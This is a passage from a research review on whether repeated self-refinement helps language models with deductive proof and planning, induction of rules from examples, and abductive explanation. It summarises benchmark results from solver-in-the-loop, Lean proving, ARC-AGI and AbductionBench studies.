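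The gain depended on how the model checked its plan. The critique prompt included the rules of Blocksworld and told the model to go through the actions in order, check that each was allowed, and write out the resulting state. With these instructions, accuracy on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks rose from 55.7% to 79.5%. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 64.0% when the prompt left out the rules and the procedure but asked the model to verify each action, and from 56.1% to 57.5% when the prompt asked only for a general chain-of-thought check.

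Bohnet and colleagues compared the revised plans with a single first plan, not with an equal number of new ones. But extra samples alone probably don't explain the gain, because in the earlier study a majority vote among 15 answers raised GPT-4's Blocksworld score only from 40% to 42%. Gemini also rarely rejected a correct plan, so revision had little chance to spoil one. Its usual mistake was to accept a wrong plan too early.

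There is less evidence about how well newer models judge individual steps of a derivation. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes models rejecting valid steps that leave out some detail and accepting formally invalid ones, but these are examples, not error rates.

### Searching is not the same as deriving

Results on planning and constraint problems, including Stav and colleagues' large gains on SAT, are only indirect evidence about deduction, because checking an answer to such a problem is deductive but finding one is mostly search. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) treats SAT as a search problem.

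A search can prove that a conclusion does not follow from its premises by finding a countermodel, an assignment that makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. To prove that the conclusion does follow, a derivation must rule out every countermodel. A language model can get better at finding assignments without getting better at ruling out countermodels.

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested the two skills separately. GPT-4o picked out the conclusions that followed from a set of premises 86.3% of the time, but built a correct countermodel only 10.0% of the time. The reasoning model o3 scored 98.8% and 98.7%, so the gap may be small in models that reason at length. A gap remained in *MathConstraint* (2026), where Claude 4.6 Sonnet was right about whether a solution existed 72.0% of the time, but only 18.5% of its answers passed an exact check. Some of that difference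 arises because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Outside checks also help recent models with search. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) gave models logic puzzles and a program that could check the board at any point and identify which rule a move had broken. GPT-5.2 solved 20.2% of the puzzles in a single attempt and 56.0% with repeated checking, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.3% to 30.0%. The attempts with checking took a median of 29 turns, so the improvement reflects both feedback and much more computation.

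### Leaving the deduction to a solver

Another approach is to have the model translate the question into formal logic and let a solver, a program that applies the rules of logic, derive the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023) introduced a way to refine the translation. If the solver reports an error, the model receives its faulty translation, the error message and some examples of common mistakes with their corrections. It then revises the translation, repeating the process until the solver reports no error or the model reaches a fixed limit on revisions. The solver does all the deducing, so refinement can only improve the translation. A translation that runs but has the wrong meaning produces no error message, so it never gets revised.

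In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had the model write programs in answer set programming (ASP), a language that can express rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". A solver called Clingo ran each program and returned its answer as well as any error messages. The model then either accepted the output or rewrote the program, up to ten times. The prompt included a short guide to the language but no solved examples of the tasks.

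The test covered five models and 1,000 problems: large zebra puzzles, unusual Sudokus, a version of Blocksworld with disguised vocabulary, and questions about rules with exceptions or conflicts. The models averaged 51.3% when they answered directly, 54.6% when they wrote one program, and 78.0% when they could revise it.

| Model | Direct answer | One program | With revisions | Accepted answers that were wrong |
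|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 83.7% | 93.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.3% | 65.1% | 86.9% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 63.4% | 36.6% | 82.3% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.3% | 56.3% | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.3% | 31.5% | 45.0% | 37.3% |

o4-mini did worse with the solver than when answering directly, until it could revise its programs. DeepSeek-V3, the only non-reasoning model, made the most revisions (5.4 per problem, against 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro) and gained less than most. Ishay and Lee compared writing one program with writing up to eleven, but did not compare revising a program with writing several fresh ones, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) also found that solver feedback helped models recover from mistakes in their programs.

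The zebra puzzles are strictly deductive, because the clues determine the solution. On one set of them, average accuracy rose from 49.8% to 88.5% after revising. Conclusions from rules with exceptions are defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them. On questions that asked whether such a conclusion held under at least one consistent reading of the rules, average accuracy barely changed, from 80.3% to 81.0%. Three of the five models did worse after revising, including DeepSeek-V3, which fell from 71.0% to 55.3%.

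Ishay and Lee also counted what was wrong with the reasoning models' final programs for the zebra puzzles and Sudokus:

| Fault | No revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Program would not run | 360 | 18 |
| Ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Gave a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |
| Gave no solution | 116 | 104 |

Nearly all of the net improvement came from programs that would not run at first. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong solution or none fell only from 233 to 231. Revision may still have corrected many logical errors, because some programs with syntax errors also had logical errors that showed up only once they ran.

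### A mistranslation that the solver accepts

Ishay and Lee give an example with six houses, in which each occupant has a different occupation. The model's first program assigned every occupation to exactly one house, but did not require every house to have exactly one occupation. A smaller version shows why this matters. Suppose there are two houses and two occupations, lawyer and architect, and the only clue is that the lawyer lives in house 1. The program allows two solutions:

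- The lawyer is in house 1 and the architect is in house 2.
- One person in house 1 is both the lawyer and the architect.

Both satisfy the program, so the solver can correctly return the second, even though only the first solves the puzzle. With six houses, before any clues are applied, the faulty rule allows 6⁶ = 46,656 ways to place the occupations, but only 6! = 720 of them put one in each house.

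The solver returned a solution in which the person in house 1 was both an architect and a lawyer, and house 3 was a loft, an apartment, a studio and a cabin. The model rejected this solution and added the missing requirement, and the next program gave the correct one.

Other mistranslations are harder to notice. If the model leaves out a clue, the solution can look correct, and someone has to compare it with the original text to find the problem. Missing constraints made up 32 of the 56 faults that Ishay and Lee counted on their hardest zebra puzzles. An extra constraint is safer than a missing one, because if the puzzle has one solution and the program has no other fault, the solver will find either that solution or none. Finding none shows that something is wrong, although it gives the model little help in locating the mistake.

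A sound solver guarantees that the solution follows from the program, but not that the program matches the question, because it never receives the original text. In this study the model checked that match itself, which is how wrong answers were accepted.

Rabern and colleagues tested translation on its own by asking models to turn single sentences into logical formulas, then using a solver to check whether each formula was equivalent to the correct one. Of 1,803 wrong translations, 50.2% were well-formed but had the wrong meaning, so they would not have caused an error message. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, and o3 translated 95.3% of the sentences correctly. But the six-house puzzle has 25 clues, and mistranslating even one can make the answer wrong.

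### Revising proofs with Lean

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. In most tests of theorem provers, the theorem is already written in Lean, so the model only has to find a proof, without first translating the theorem. These tests provide the most direct evidence on whether refinement helps with deduction.

Even for deduction, researchers have to specify what counts as success, because Lean will compile a file even if the user has left a gap in a proof by writing "sorry". In *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026), DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced proofs that compiled for 15.1% of statements, but proofs without gaps for only 7.3%.

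*MathAdv* (2026) reports that many failed proofs start from a reasonable idea but skip a step, use an unsuitable command or cite a lemma that doesn't exist. Lean's error messages show where a proof fails but not always why. *Compile to Compress* (2026) found that three messages accounted for just over half of one prover's failures on MiniF2F, a set of 244 school competition problems. One, "unknown identifier", usually means that the proof uses a name Lean doesn't recognise, which is often easy to fix. The most common message means that an automatic method for linear inequalities could not prove a claim, which may be false, or true but in need of another lemma first.

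*OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to revise proofs using Lean's messages and similar proofs that Lean had already verified. With 32 tries per theorem and many rounds of revision in each, the model proved 93.3% of MiniF2F and 11.3% of PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems. With 32 tries and no revision, it proved 88.4% and 7.0%. An earlier prover, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), allowed two rounds of correction after the first attempt. Its published PutnamBench score with correction was 8.6%, and Ma and colleagues measured 5.0% without correction.

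These comparisons give revision far more computation, but other results from Ma and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. With eight attempts in total, split in the best way between revisions and fresh starts, their model proved 87.5% of MiniF2F and 6.4% of PutnamBench, nearly as many as with 32 unrevised attempts. The same was true on their other three benchmarks. Revision therefore seems to have cut the attempts needed to roughly a quarter, although the researchers chose the split after seeing the results, and a revised attempt has a longer prompt. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) cites a much larger saving, of 32 to 128 times, from another study.

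More rounds are not always better than more fresh starts. With 256 attempts in total, chains of 16 rounds (a first attempt and 15 revisions) worked best on four of the five benchmarks. On PutnamBench, chains of eight rounds solved 11.3% of the problems and chains of 16 solved 10.7%, a difference of about four problems.

Let p₈ and p₁₆ be the probabilities that a chain of eight or 16 rounds proves a given theorem. The budget pays for 32 short chains or 16 long ones, and the probabilities that at least one succeeds are

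1 − (1 − p₈)³² and 1 − (1 − p₁₆)¹⁶.

The long chains are better only if 1 − p₁₆ < (1 − p₈)², that is, if p₁₆ > 2p₈ − p₈². If p₈ is 5%, for example, p₁₆ must exceed 9.75%. In other words, after eight failed rounds, another eight must be more likely to succeed than eight rounds from a fresh start.

*VERITAS* (2026) first sampled complete proofs from Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, then built on the parts of failed proofs that Lean had verified. This second phase found 37 more proofs with Haiku and 53 with Luna. It found about 70% of them by the end of its first round, while the theorems it never proved went through nearly four rounds on average, so the correction rate seems to fall quickly. More than 40% of the new proofs kept the opening steps of a rejected attempt and replaced the rest.

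Keeping part of a failed proof is a disadvantage if its whole plan is wrong. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) gives the example of a 1966 Putnam problem, which is to prove that the nth positive integer that is not a perfect square is n plus the square root of n, rounded to the nearest integer. The first proof relied on a logically flawed chain of lemmas, and revision kept returning to it. Fresh attempts with the same amount of computation found a valid proof. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports the opposite result for a 2025 Putnam problem, which revision solved in five rounds and independent attempts failed to solve in ten. Each result comes from a single problem, so neither is strong evidence about which method is better in general.

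Starting a proof over may become more valuable as models improve. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the first error in a stronger model's proof tends to be in logic, not syntax, although there were few such failures. If that holds for Lean, a larger share of its error messages will come from proofs that need a different plan rather than from slips the model can fix in place.

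## Does repeated refinement help with induction?

When Lean accepts a proof without gaps, the theorem follows from its assumptions. No program can give the same guarantee for an induction. A program can reliably check whether a rule fits the known cases by running it on them, but a rule that fits them may still fail on new ones.

### Propose, test, revise

Qiu and colleagues built this check into a loop with two settings, the number of rules the model proposes at a time (N) and the maximum number of times it may propose rules (T).

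1. The model reads the known examples and proposes N rules.
2. A program runs each rule on those examples. A rule's score is the share of them it gets right.
3. The program keeps the rule with the highest score.
4. If that rule gets every known example right, the loop stops.
5. Otherwise, the model receives the examples that the rule got wrong, with the correct output and the rule's output for each, and proposes N new rules. The loop stops after T sets of proposals even if no rule has passed.

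With T = 1 the model never revises, and with T = 3 it can revise twice.

In the list task from earlier, [3, 8, 5] gives 3, [1, 9, 4] gives 1 and [6, 2, 7] gives 6. If the model proposes "take the smallest number", the rule fits the first two lists and scores 2/3. The model then gets feedback that [6, 2, 7] should give 6 but the rule gave 2. It may then propose "take the first number", which scores 3/3 and ends the loop.

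Qiu and colleagues ran the loop with GPT-4 in 2023. The table shows task accuracy, the share of tasks where the final rule got every held-out example right.

| Procedure | MiniSCAN | List Functions | ACRE | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, no revision | 46.0% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 3.8% |
| One rule, up to two revisions | 95.0% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 6.9% |
| Best of five rules, no revision | 70.0% | 52.4% | 48.0% | 9.2% |
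| Best of five rules, up to two revisions | 85.0% | 61.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% |

Revising a single rule doubled the score on MiniSCAN and added ten points on List Functions, but it solved only two more tasks out of 100 on ACRE and four more out of 130 on MiniARC. Fresh sampling with a program picking the best rule (third row) did about as well as revision on every dataset except MiniSCAN, although it used five proposals where revision used at most three.

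MiniSCAN may suit revision because its rule is a small grammar with a separate entry for each invented word. A wrong output often shows which entry is at fault, and the model can change that entry without affecting the rest. MiniSCAN also has 14 known examples, more than any of the other datasets.

ACRE shows the opposite problem. In the earlier example, objects A and B light the machine together, and A also lights it alone, so the correct label for B is "undetermined". A model that labels both objects as Blickets still predicts both scenes correctly. The loop finds no error, so it stops with the wrong answer.

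### Who applies the rule?

Qiu and colleagues also tried a version without the program, in which GPT-4 judged its own rules, wrote its own feedback and applied the final rule to the held-out examples. This version scored much lower, and they concluded that the model was good at proposing rules but bad at working out what the rules imply. A third version, in which a program ran the loop but GPT-4 applied the final rule, helps to show which steps lowered the scores. All three versions allowed five rules at a time and two revisions.

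| Tests the rules | Applies the final rule | MiniSCAN | List Functions | ACRE | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 85.0% | 61.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% |
| Program | GPT-4 | 0% | 50.0% | 47.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0% | 52.0% | 32.0% | 9.2% |

On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 scored zero even with rules that were right 85% of the time, so the zero in the last row isn't evidence of how well it revised them. On List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 did slightly better with the rules it had judged itself. ACRE was the only task where judging its own rules clearly lowered its score beyond the loss from applying them. The low scores are therefore mostly evidence that GPT-4 was bad at applying rules, which is a deductive skill, and only weak evidence that it was bad at revising them.

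### Why a rule can pass every known case and still be wrong

When "take the smallest number" fails on [6, 2, 7], the model can also repair it by changing it to "take the smallest number, unless the list contains a 7, in which case take the first". This rule also scores 3/3 and ends the loop. On a held-out list such as [5, 1, 8], it gives 1, but the right answer is 5.

Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to revise a rule by adding an exception for a particular example and keeping the rest, so it usually failed when its first idea was entirely wrong. In one task, its first rule was to remove the number 2 from the list. Its revised rule was to remove the 6 if the list contained one, and otherwise the 2.

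A wrong rule can also pass by luck, and the chance of that grows with the number of attempts. Suppose that a wrong rule has a probability q of getting any one known case right, independently of the others. It passes all k cases with probability qᵏ, and the probability that at least one of M wrong rules passes is

1 − (1 − qᵏ)ᴹ.

Suppose a wrong rule has a 50% chance of fitting each known case (q = 0.5). With three known cases, as in MiniARC, a single wrong rule fits them all 12.5% of the time, but at least one of ten wrong rules does so 74% of the time. With eight known cases, as in List Functions, the chance that at least one of ten fits them all is about 4%. These figures understate how often a wrong rule passes after revision, because the model has seen which cases its rule failed and can write exceptions for exactly those.

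More rounds don't usually destroy a right rule, though. If the known examples are correct, a right rule passes them all and the loop stops, so the corruption rate is zero. Accuracy still doesn't approach 100%, as it would in the earlier formula for repeated rounds with a corruption rate of zero, because a wrong rule that passes every example also stops the loop, and the model never gets another chance to correct it.

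Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

| | Right rule | Wrong rule that passes | Still failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first proposal | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| After one revision | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| After two revisions | 55 | 15 | 30 |

Revision raises the share of tasks with a rule that passes the known cases from 45% to 70%, but the share with a correct rule rises only from 40% to 55%. Checking only the known cases would therefore overstate the improvement. A passing rule is also less likely to be correct after revision (79%, down from 89%).

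Errors in the known examples make refinement less reliable, because a correct rule then fails the test and the model is prompted for another. Qiu and colleagues changed one or two numbers in the output of one of the eight known examples in each List Functions task. With revision, GPT-3.5's task accuracy fell from 35.6% to 15.6% and Claude 2's from 36.0% to 13.2%. GPT-4 with a single unrevised rule fell only from 42.4% to 38.8%. GPT-4 with revision also did substantially worse, so the difference is probably not due only to model strength.

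Choosing among more candidates carries the same risk as revising more often. With revision, GPT-4 scored 95% on MiniSCAN when it proposed one rule at a time and 85% when it proposed five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that choosing the best-fitting rule sometimes meant choosing one that generalised badly. The five rules may also have been worse on average, because the researchers had to make the model's output more random to get different ones.

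### More rounds when the model checks its own rules

*LogiDynamics* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) compared three ways of solving a problem from examples. In the paper's terms, a model uses induction when it answers directly, abduction plus deduction when it first states a pattern and then applies it, and automatic inference when it uses an ordinary chain of thought. All three are induction in the sense used in this report.

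On List Functions, stating the pattern first helped when the model chose from a list of answers (52.9% against 45.0% on average) but hurt slightly when it wrote its own (40.9% against 43.9%). Zheng and colleagues found that models were worse at working out complex patterns than at applying them, and that a long explanation could interrupt the simple sequence of examples that a direct answer continues.

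They then extended the second method in two ways. In selection, the model proposed up to ten patterns and chose one. In refinement, it checked its pattern and wrote a new one if necessary, for up to five rounds. They call refinement "Holmesian", following Bird. The name doesn't quite fit, because Bird's elimination needs a complete list of hypotheses, and a model that keeps writing new patterns never has a complete list.

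Selection improved scores with up to five candidates but made them worse with ten. Refinement generally stopped helping after one round, except for GPT-4o on List Functions, which improved in every round. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being better than GPT-4o-mini at noticing that a pattern was wrong, and to its List Functions patterns being Python programs, which are easier to check and correct than the free text it wrote for RAVEN, a set of matrix puzzles.

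The first reason has some support, since GPT-4o-mini did not improve in the same way. The second is harder to judge because the puzzles changed along with the format. Qiu and colleagues had compared formats on the same tasks. On List Functions, rules written in Python scored 65.6% and rules in English scored 61.2%. On MiniARC, Python scored 13.8% and English 14.6%. But a program ran the rules in both cases in their loop, so the comparison can't show whether code helps a model that has to do its own checking.

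Combining selection with refinement raised GPT-4o's score on List Functions from 46.8% to 61.6%, so the gain can't be attributed to refinement alone. The combination also used 25 times as many tokens as a chain of thought. When DeepSeek-V3 could choose how many rounds to run, up to a limit, its score rose by a similar amount, from 57.2% to 69.6%, with only about 2.5 to 3.5 times the tokens.

### Revising the rule instead of the code

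All of these models are at least a year old, and researchers have since moved to harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 is a more difficult version of Chollet's ARC, with 120 tasks in its public evaluation set. Zhu (2026), in *Think Through a Bottleneck*, used it to test whether refinement works better when the model can't see its earlier working. The method, Hourglass Reasoning, splits the task into separate calls to the same model:

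1. The model reads the known grids and writes a description of how to divide a grid into parts, along with working notes about each example.
2. In a fresh context, it uses these to write a transformation rule. The notes are then thrown away.
3. In another fresh context, it turns the description and the rule into a program.
4. If the program gets a known grid wrong, a new call revises the description and the rule and writes the program again. This can happen up to five times.

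The known grids are available at every step. The comparison method, a version of Self-Refine, writes a program directly and edits it using the same feedback, also up to five times.

| Model and method | One run | Best of up to five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Self-Refine | 51.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.5, Hourglass | 60.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Self-Refine | 54.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hourglass | 62.4% | 86.7% |

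The second column counts a puzzle as solved if any run solved it, so achieving that score in practice requires someone who can recognise the right answer. With GPT-5.5, Hourglass also used about three times as many tokens as Self-Refine, and with Gemini it used twice as many.

Zhu's explanation is that a model with everything in one context tends to patch its program with special cases, such as a branch for one position in one grid. The number of calls suggests that this is common. Self-Refine with GPT-5.5 averaged 1.4 calls per run. A run that never fits the known grids takes six calls, so if the average applies to ARC-AGI-2, at most 8% of runs can have ended that way. Since the score was only 51.9%, at least 40% of runs must have produced a program that got every known grid right and then failed a test grid. The same calculation for Hourglass, whose first three steps take three of its 3.7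 calls, gives a minimum of about 25%. These are lower limits, but they fit Zhu's claim that Hourglass leads to fewer false rules.

With GPT-5.5, Hourglass averaged less than one revision per run, so much of its advantage probably came from a better first rule. In another test, Zhu gave the first three steps to a weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had the stronger model do the revising. The revisions did not make up for the weaker start, and the score for a single run fell from 60.6% to 40.1% with GPT-5.5 and from 62.4% to 54.3% with the stronger Gemini model.

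The fresh contexts may matter more than the written rule. When the reviser saw only the program, GPT-5.5 scored 58.1% and Gemini scored 72.8%, ten points higher than with the rule. When Self-Refine had to write the same description and rule in a single context, its scores fell to 41.5% with GPT-5.5 and 31.6% with Gemini.

Zhu also used 144 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few pairs of phrases. For these puzzles, the models had to write a rule in words rather than code, and a separate call to the model applied it.

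| Model | Direct answer | Self-Refine | Hourglass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 32.6% | 63.1% |

Self-Refine roughly halved both models' scores. Revision itself may not have caused the drop, because the direct answers involved no written rule, and much of the loss could have come from stating the rule badly or misapplying it. The result does suggest that, when no program can run their rules, models still have the trouble GPT-4 had with its own MiniSCAN rules in 2023.

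### Finding the faulty part of a rule

A failed test shows that a rule is wrong, but not where. In *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to help the model find the error. Their model writes each rule in Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of logical statements and running it means proving a goal from them. A second program records the proof as a tree that shows every goal, the values it used and the smaller goals it depended on. The model searches the tree for the faulty step and revises that part of the rule.

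The method comes from Ehud Shapiro's work on debugging in the early 1980s. A Prolog statement has the form "H if B₁ and … and Bₖ". The statement is faulty if, in a particular use, B₁ to Bₖ are all true under the intended rule but H is false. The opposite fault occurs when the program can't prove something that is true under the intended rule.

One of their examples has four points in a chain, a → b → c → d, and the intended rule is that a point is reachable if any number of links leads to it. The model's program covers only one or two links, so it fails to prove that d is reachable from a. The tree shows that the program went from a to b and then looked for a direct link from b to d. The right repair is to check whether d is *reachable* from b, which makes the statement refer to itself and covers a chain of any length. Adding a special case for three links would pass the same test but fail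 on a chain of four links.

On ARC-AGI-2, eight searches ran in parallel, each producing a first program and up to nine revisions. A vote then chose two programs, since the benchmark allows two answers.

| Model | First programs | Revised using outputs and error messages | Revised using proof trees as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 49.2% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 43.3% | 53.3% |
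| GPT-5.2, low effort | 8.3% | not tested | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 85.0% | not tested | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 3.8% | not tested | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8% | not tested | 2.5% |

Most of the gain for the two Gemini models came from ordinary feedback, and the proof trees added another 7.5 to 10 points. Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts, because each search could produce ten programs with revision and only one without, and the study doesn't compare revision with an equal number of programs written from scratch.

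Claude hardly improved when it revised its own programs, but when it revised programs by Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the score from 27.9% to 42.9%. On net, it corrected about 21% of Gemini's failures and 1% of its own. Qiu, Zou and colleagues conclude that revision works when the first rule is already close to the right one. This agrees with the results when Zhu weakened the first steps of Hourglass, and with GPT-4's tendency to add exceptions to its first proposal.

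Claude's difficulty may have been partly with Prolog, however, and Gemini's programs would have given it working code to build on. The language certainly mattered in another test, on two sets of matrix puzzles with the model Qwen3-Coder:

| Language and feedback | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Prolog, no revision | 34.0% | 28.2% |
| Prolog, outputs and errors | 39.6% | 34.0% |
| Prolog, proof trees as well | 88.6% | 93.6% |
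| Python, no revision | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| Python, outputs and errors | 81.6% | 88.6% |

In Prolog, the trees greatly improved the results after at most two revisions. But Python with ordinary feedback came within seven points of the best result on both sets, so the trees may mainly have made up for the model's poor Prolog.

### Where ARC scores stand

The public ARC-AGI-2 tasks have been available online and may have been in a model's training data, so a score of 98.3% on them may overstate how well the model would do on new tasks. The annual ARC Prize competition uses private tasks and limits how much computing power each entry can use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 winning score as 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner reached 91.25% in December 2026 and three other teams passed 85%.

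Difficulty in finding the rule from a few grids therefore no longer limits all AI systems, even on private tasks. The winning entries used symbolic reasoning and adapted to each puzzle, but their scores alone don't show how much repeated revision helped. The studies by Zhu and by Qiu, Zou and colleagues are more useful for that because they compare methods using the same model.

### When the agent chooses its next case

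In every study so far, the known cases stayed the same from round to round, so once a rule fit them all, they could not reveal any remaining errors. Peirce's coffee buyer was better off because he could draw more beans. A solver that can choose its own cases can do better still. If two rules h₁ and h₂ both fit everything known, it should try an input x for which h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x), because the result must refute at least one of them. Trying [5, 1, 8] would distinguish "take the first number" from the rule with an exception for lists containing a 7.

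He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *IDEA*, tested whether models could use this freedom. They wrote 300 puzzles of three types:

- Function Operator: the agent knows which terms some functions contain, such as sin(x) or x², and has to find the missing coefficients by choosing values of x and seeing the outputs.
- Escape Room: the agent has to work out how the paintings in a gallery determine a three-digit code. When it tries a code, it learns which digits are right.
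- Reactor: the agent combines strings of letters to discover how the machine joins them, then has to make a target string.

The IDEA agent writes a first hypothesis, plans how to test or use it, acts, and revises the hypothesis when it judges that the results warrant it. Following Peirce's later account, He and colleagues call the first hypothesis abduction, the planning deduction and the revision induction. Finding the hidden rule is induction in the sense used here, although the first type of puzzle is close to deduction once the agent has enough outputs to solve for the coefficients. The IDEA agent and the comparison agent each had 15 actions and saw the results, but the comparison agent did not write down a hypothesis or a plan.

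| Solver | All puzzles | Function Operator | Escape Room | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no written hypothesis | 43.3% | 62% | 45% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, IDEA | 50.3% | 73% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, given the rule | 66.0% | 77% | 91% | 30% |
| People | 63.3% | 66% | 56% | 68% |

Writing and revising a hypothesis gave GPT-4o seven points over a comparison agent that also had feedback, so the gain doesn't measure the full effect of feedback. GPT-4o solved only 30% of the Reactor puzzles even when it knew the rule, so its main problem there was applying the rule. Agarwal and Yamada (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Reasoning for Large Language Models*, found a much larger benefit on a task of their own, where supplying the correct hypotheses raised accuracy from 35.3% to 92.0%. How much a model gains from finding the right rule depends on whether it can apply that rule.

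He and colleagues had three graduate-student co-authors judge the hypotheses in half of the puzzles. GPT-4o's first hypothesis was correct about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for people. But fewer than 20% of the models' revisions improved the hypothesis, against 40% of people's. These 2024 models could gather new evidence, but they repeated actions that could not yield any and often kept a hypothesis that their own results contradicted. They achieved 89% of their successes within the first ten actions, while people kept solving puzzles at a good rate until the limit.

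Current models do far better in a similar setting. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent in a small interactive world without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a similar harness, according to Faisal.

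ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes how the two kinds of harness differ. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other kind preserves the model's reasoning state and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Discarding earlier reasoning helped in Hourglass, but Hourglass still kept every known example. In an interactive world, the examples are whatever the agent has seen so far, so an agent that leaves something out of its notes may lose evidence it can't easily get back.

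## Does repeated refinement help with abduction?

A solver can test a rule by trying it on another case. An explanation is usually about one thing that has already happened, such as a patient's fever or a break-in, so there may be no other case to try. The solver can instead go over the same evidence again, revise the explanation as new evidence arrives, or choose what evidence to look for next. These are different skills, and most studies test only one or two of them.

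### When a good reasoner switches

Suppose Ana hasn't turned up for a meeting. A colleague thinks she has probably forgotten, but she may be stuck on a train or ill. He rings her, and the call goes straight to voicemail, which is more likely if she is on a train with a poor signal.

| Explanation | Probability before the call | Probability of voicemail if true | Product | Probability after the call |
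|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Train | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Ill | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

By Bayes' rule, each figure in the last column is that row's product divided by 0.33, the sum of the products. The train is now the most probable explanation, at about 0.55, so a good reasoner switches to it. The first guess was still the right one to make at the time.

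Thinking about the voicemail again shouldn't change the colleague's probabilities unless he finds a mistake or an omission, such as not having considered that Ana might have gone to the wrong office. If he counted the voicemail twice, as though it were two independent observations, the probability of the train explanation would rise to 0.77 without any new evidence.

### Going over the same evidence

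Few experiments have a model revise a free-text explanation over several rounds without new evidence. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) comes close. A model answers a question, explains its answer, then criticises and rewrites the explanation for a set number of rounds. But the aim is to make the explanation faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong, so this method can succeed without bringing the model any closer to the truth. In the nearest test of accuracy, Tao and colleagues found that most models did no better on MalAlgoQA when they revised their choice of explanation than when they answered again from scratch.

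Repeated reasoning can also make a model surer of whatever it believed at the start. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this using a property of Bayes' rule: the average of the possible updated beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, should equal the current belief. Before the call, the colleague can work out that voicemail (probability 0.33) would lower the probability that Ana forgot to 0.36, and that any other outcome (probability 0.67) would raise it to 0.72. The average is 0.33 × 0.36 + 0.67 × 0.72 ≈ 0.6, which is the probability he started with. If a model's beliefs reliably move further in the direction they already leaned, it is entrenching them instead of responding to evidence. Models that did this more also made less accurate predictions.

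Another danger is van Fraassen's "bad lot", in which the true explanation isn't on the list. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions. Five leading models still chose a wrong option 55–81% of the time. Prompts that stressed safety reduced this but didn't eliminate it. A model that rarely rejects every option is unlikely to look for a better explanation, however many times it reviews the list.

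### AbductionBench: recognising explanations and thinking of them

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) combines 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and detective stories. In 21 datasets, the model gets all the evidence at once. In five, its questions or actions determine what it sees next, and in one, the evidence arrives in a fixed order. Eight language models each tried 50 problems per dataset: GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash, and three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

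On ART, the short-story dataset, the models averaged 84.5% accuracy when they chose between two explanations and 38.2% when they had to write one. On e-CARE they averaged 82.8% and 47.5%. Thinking of an explanation is probably harder than recognising one, but these figures exaggerate the difference. Guessing between two options scores 50%. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each written explanation with a single reference answer, so it may have rejected good explanations that differed from the reference. The two e-CARE tasks also require different things, at least in the published version.

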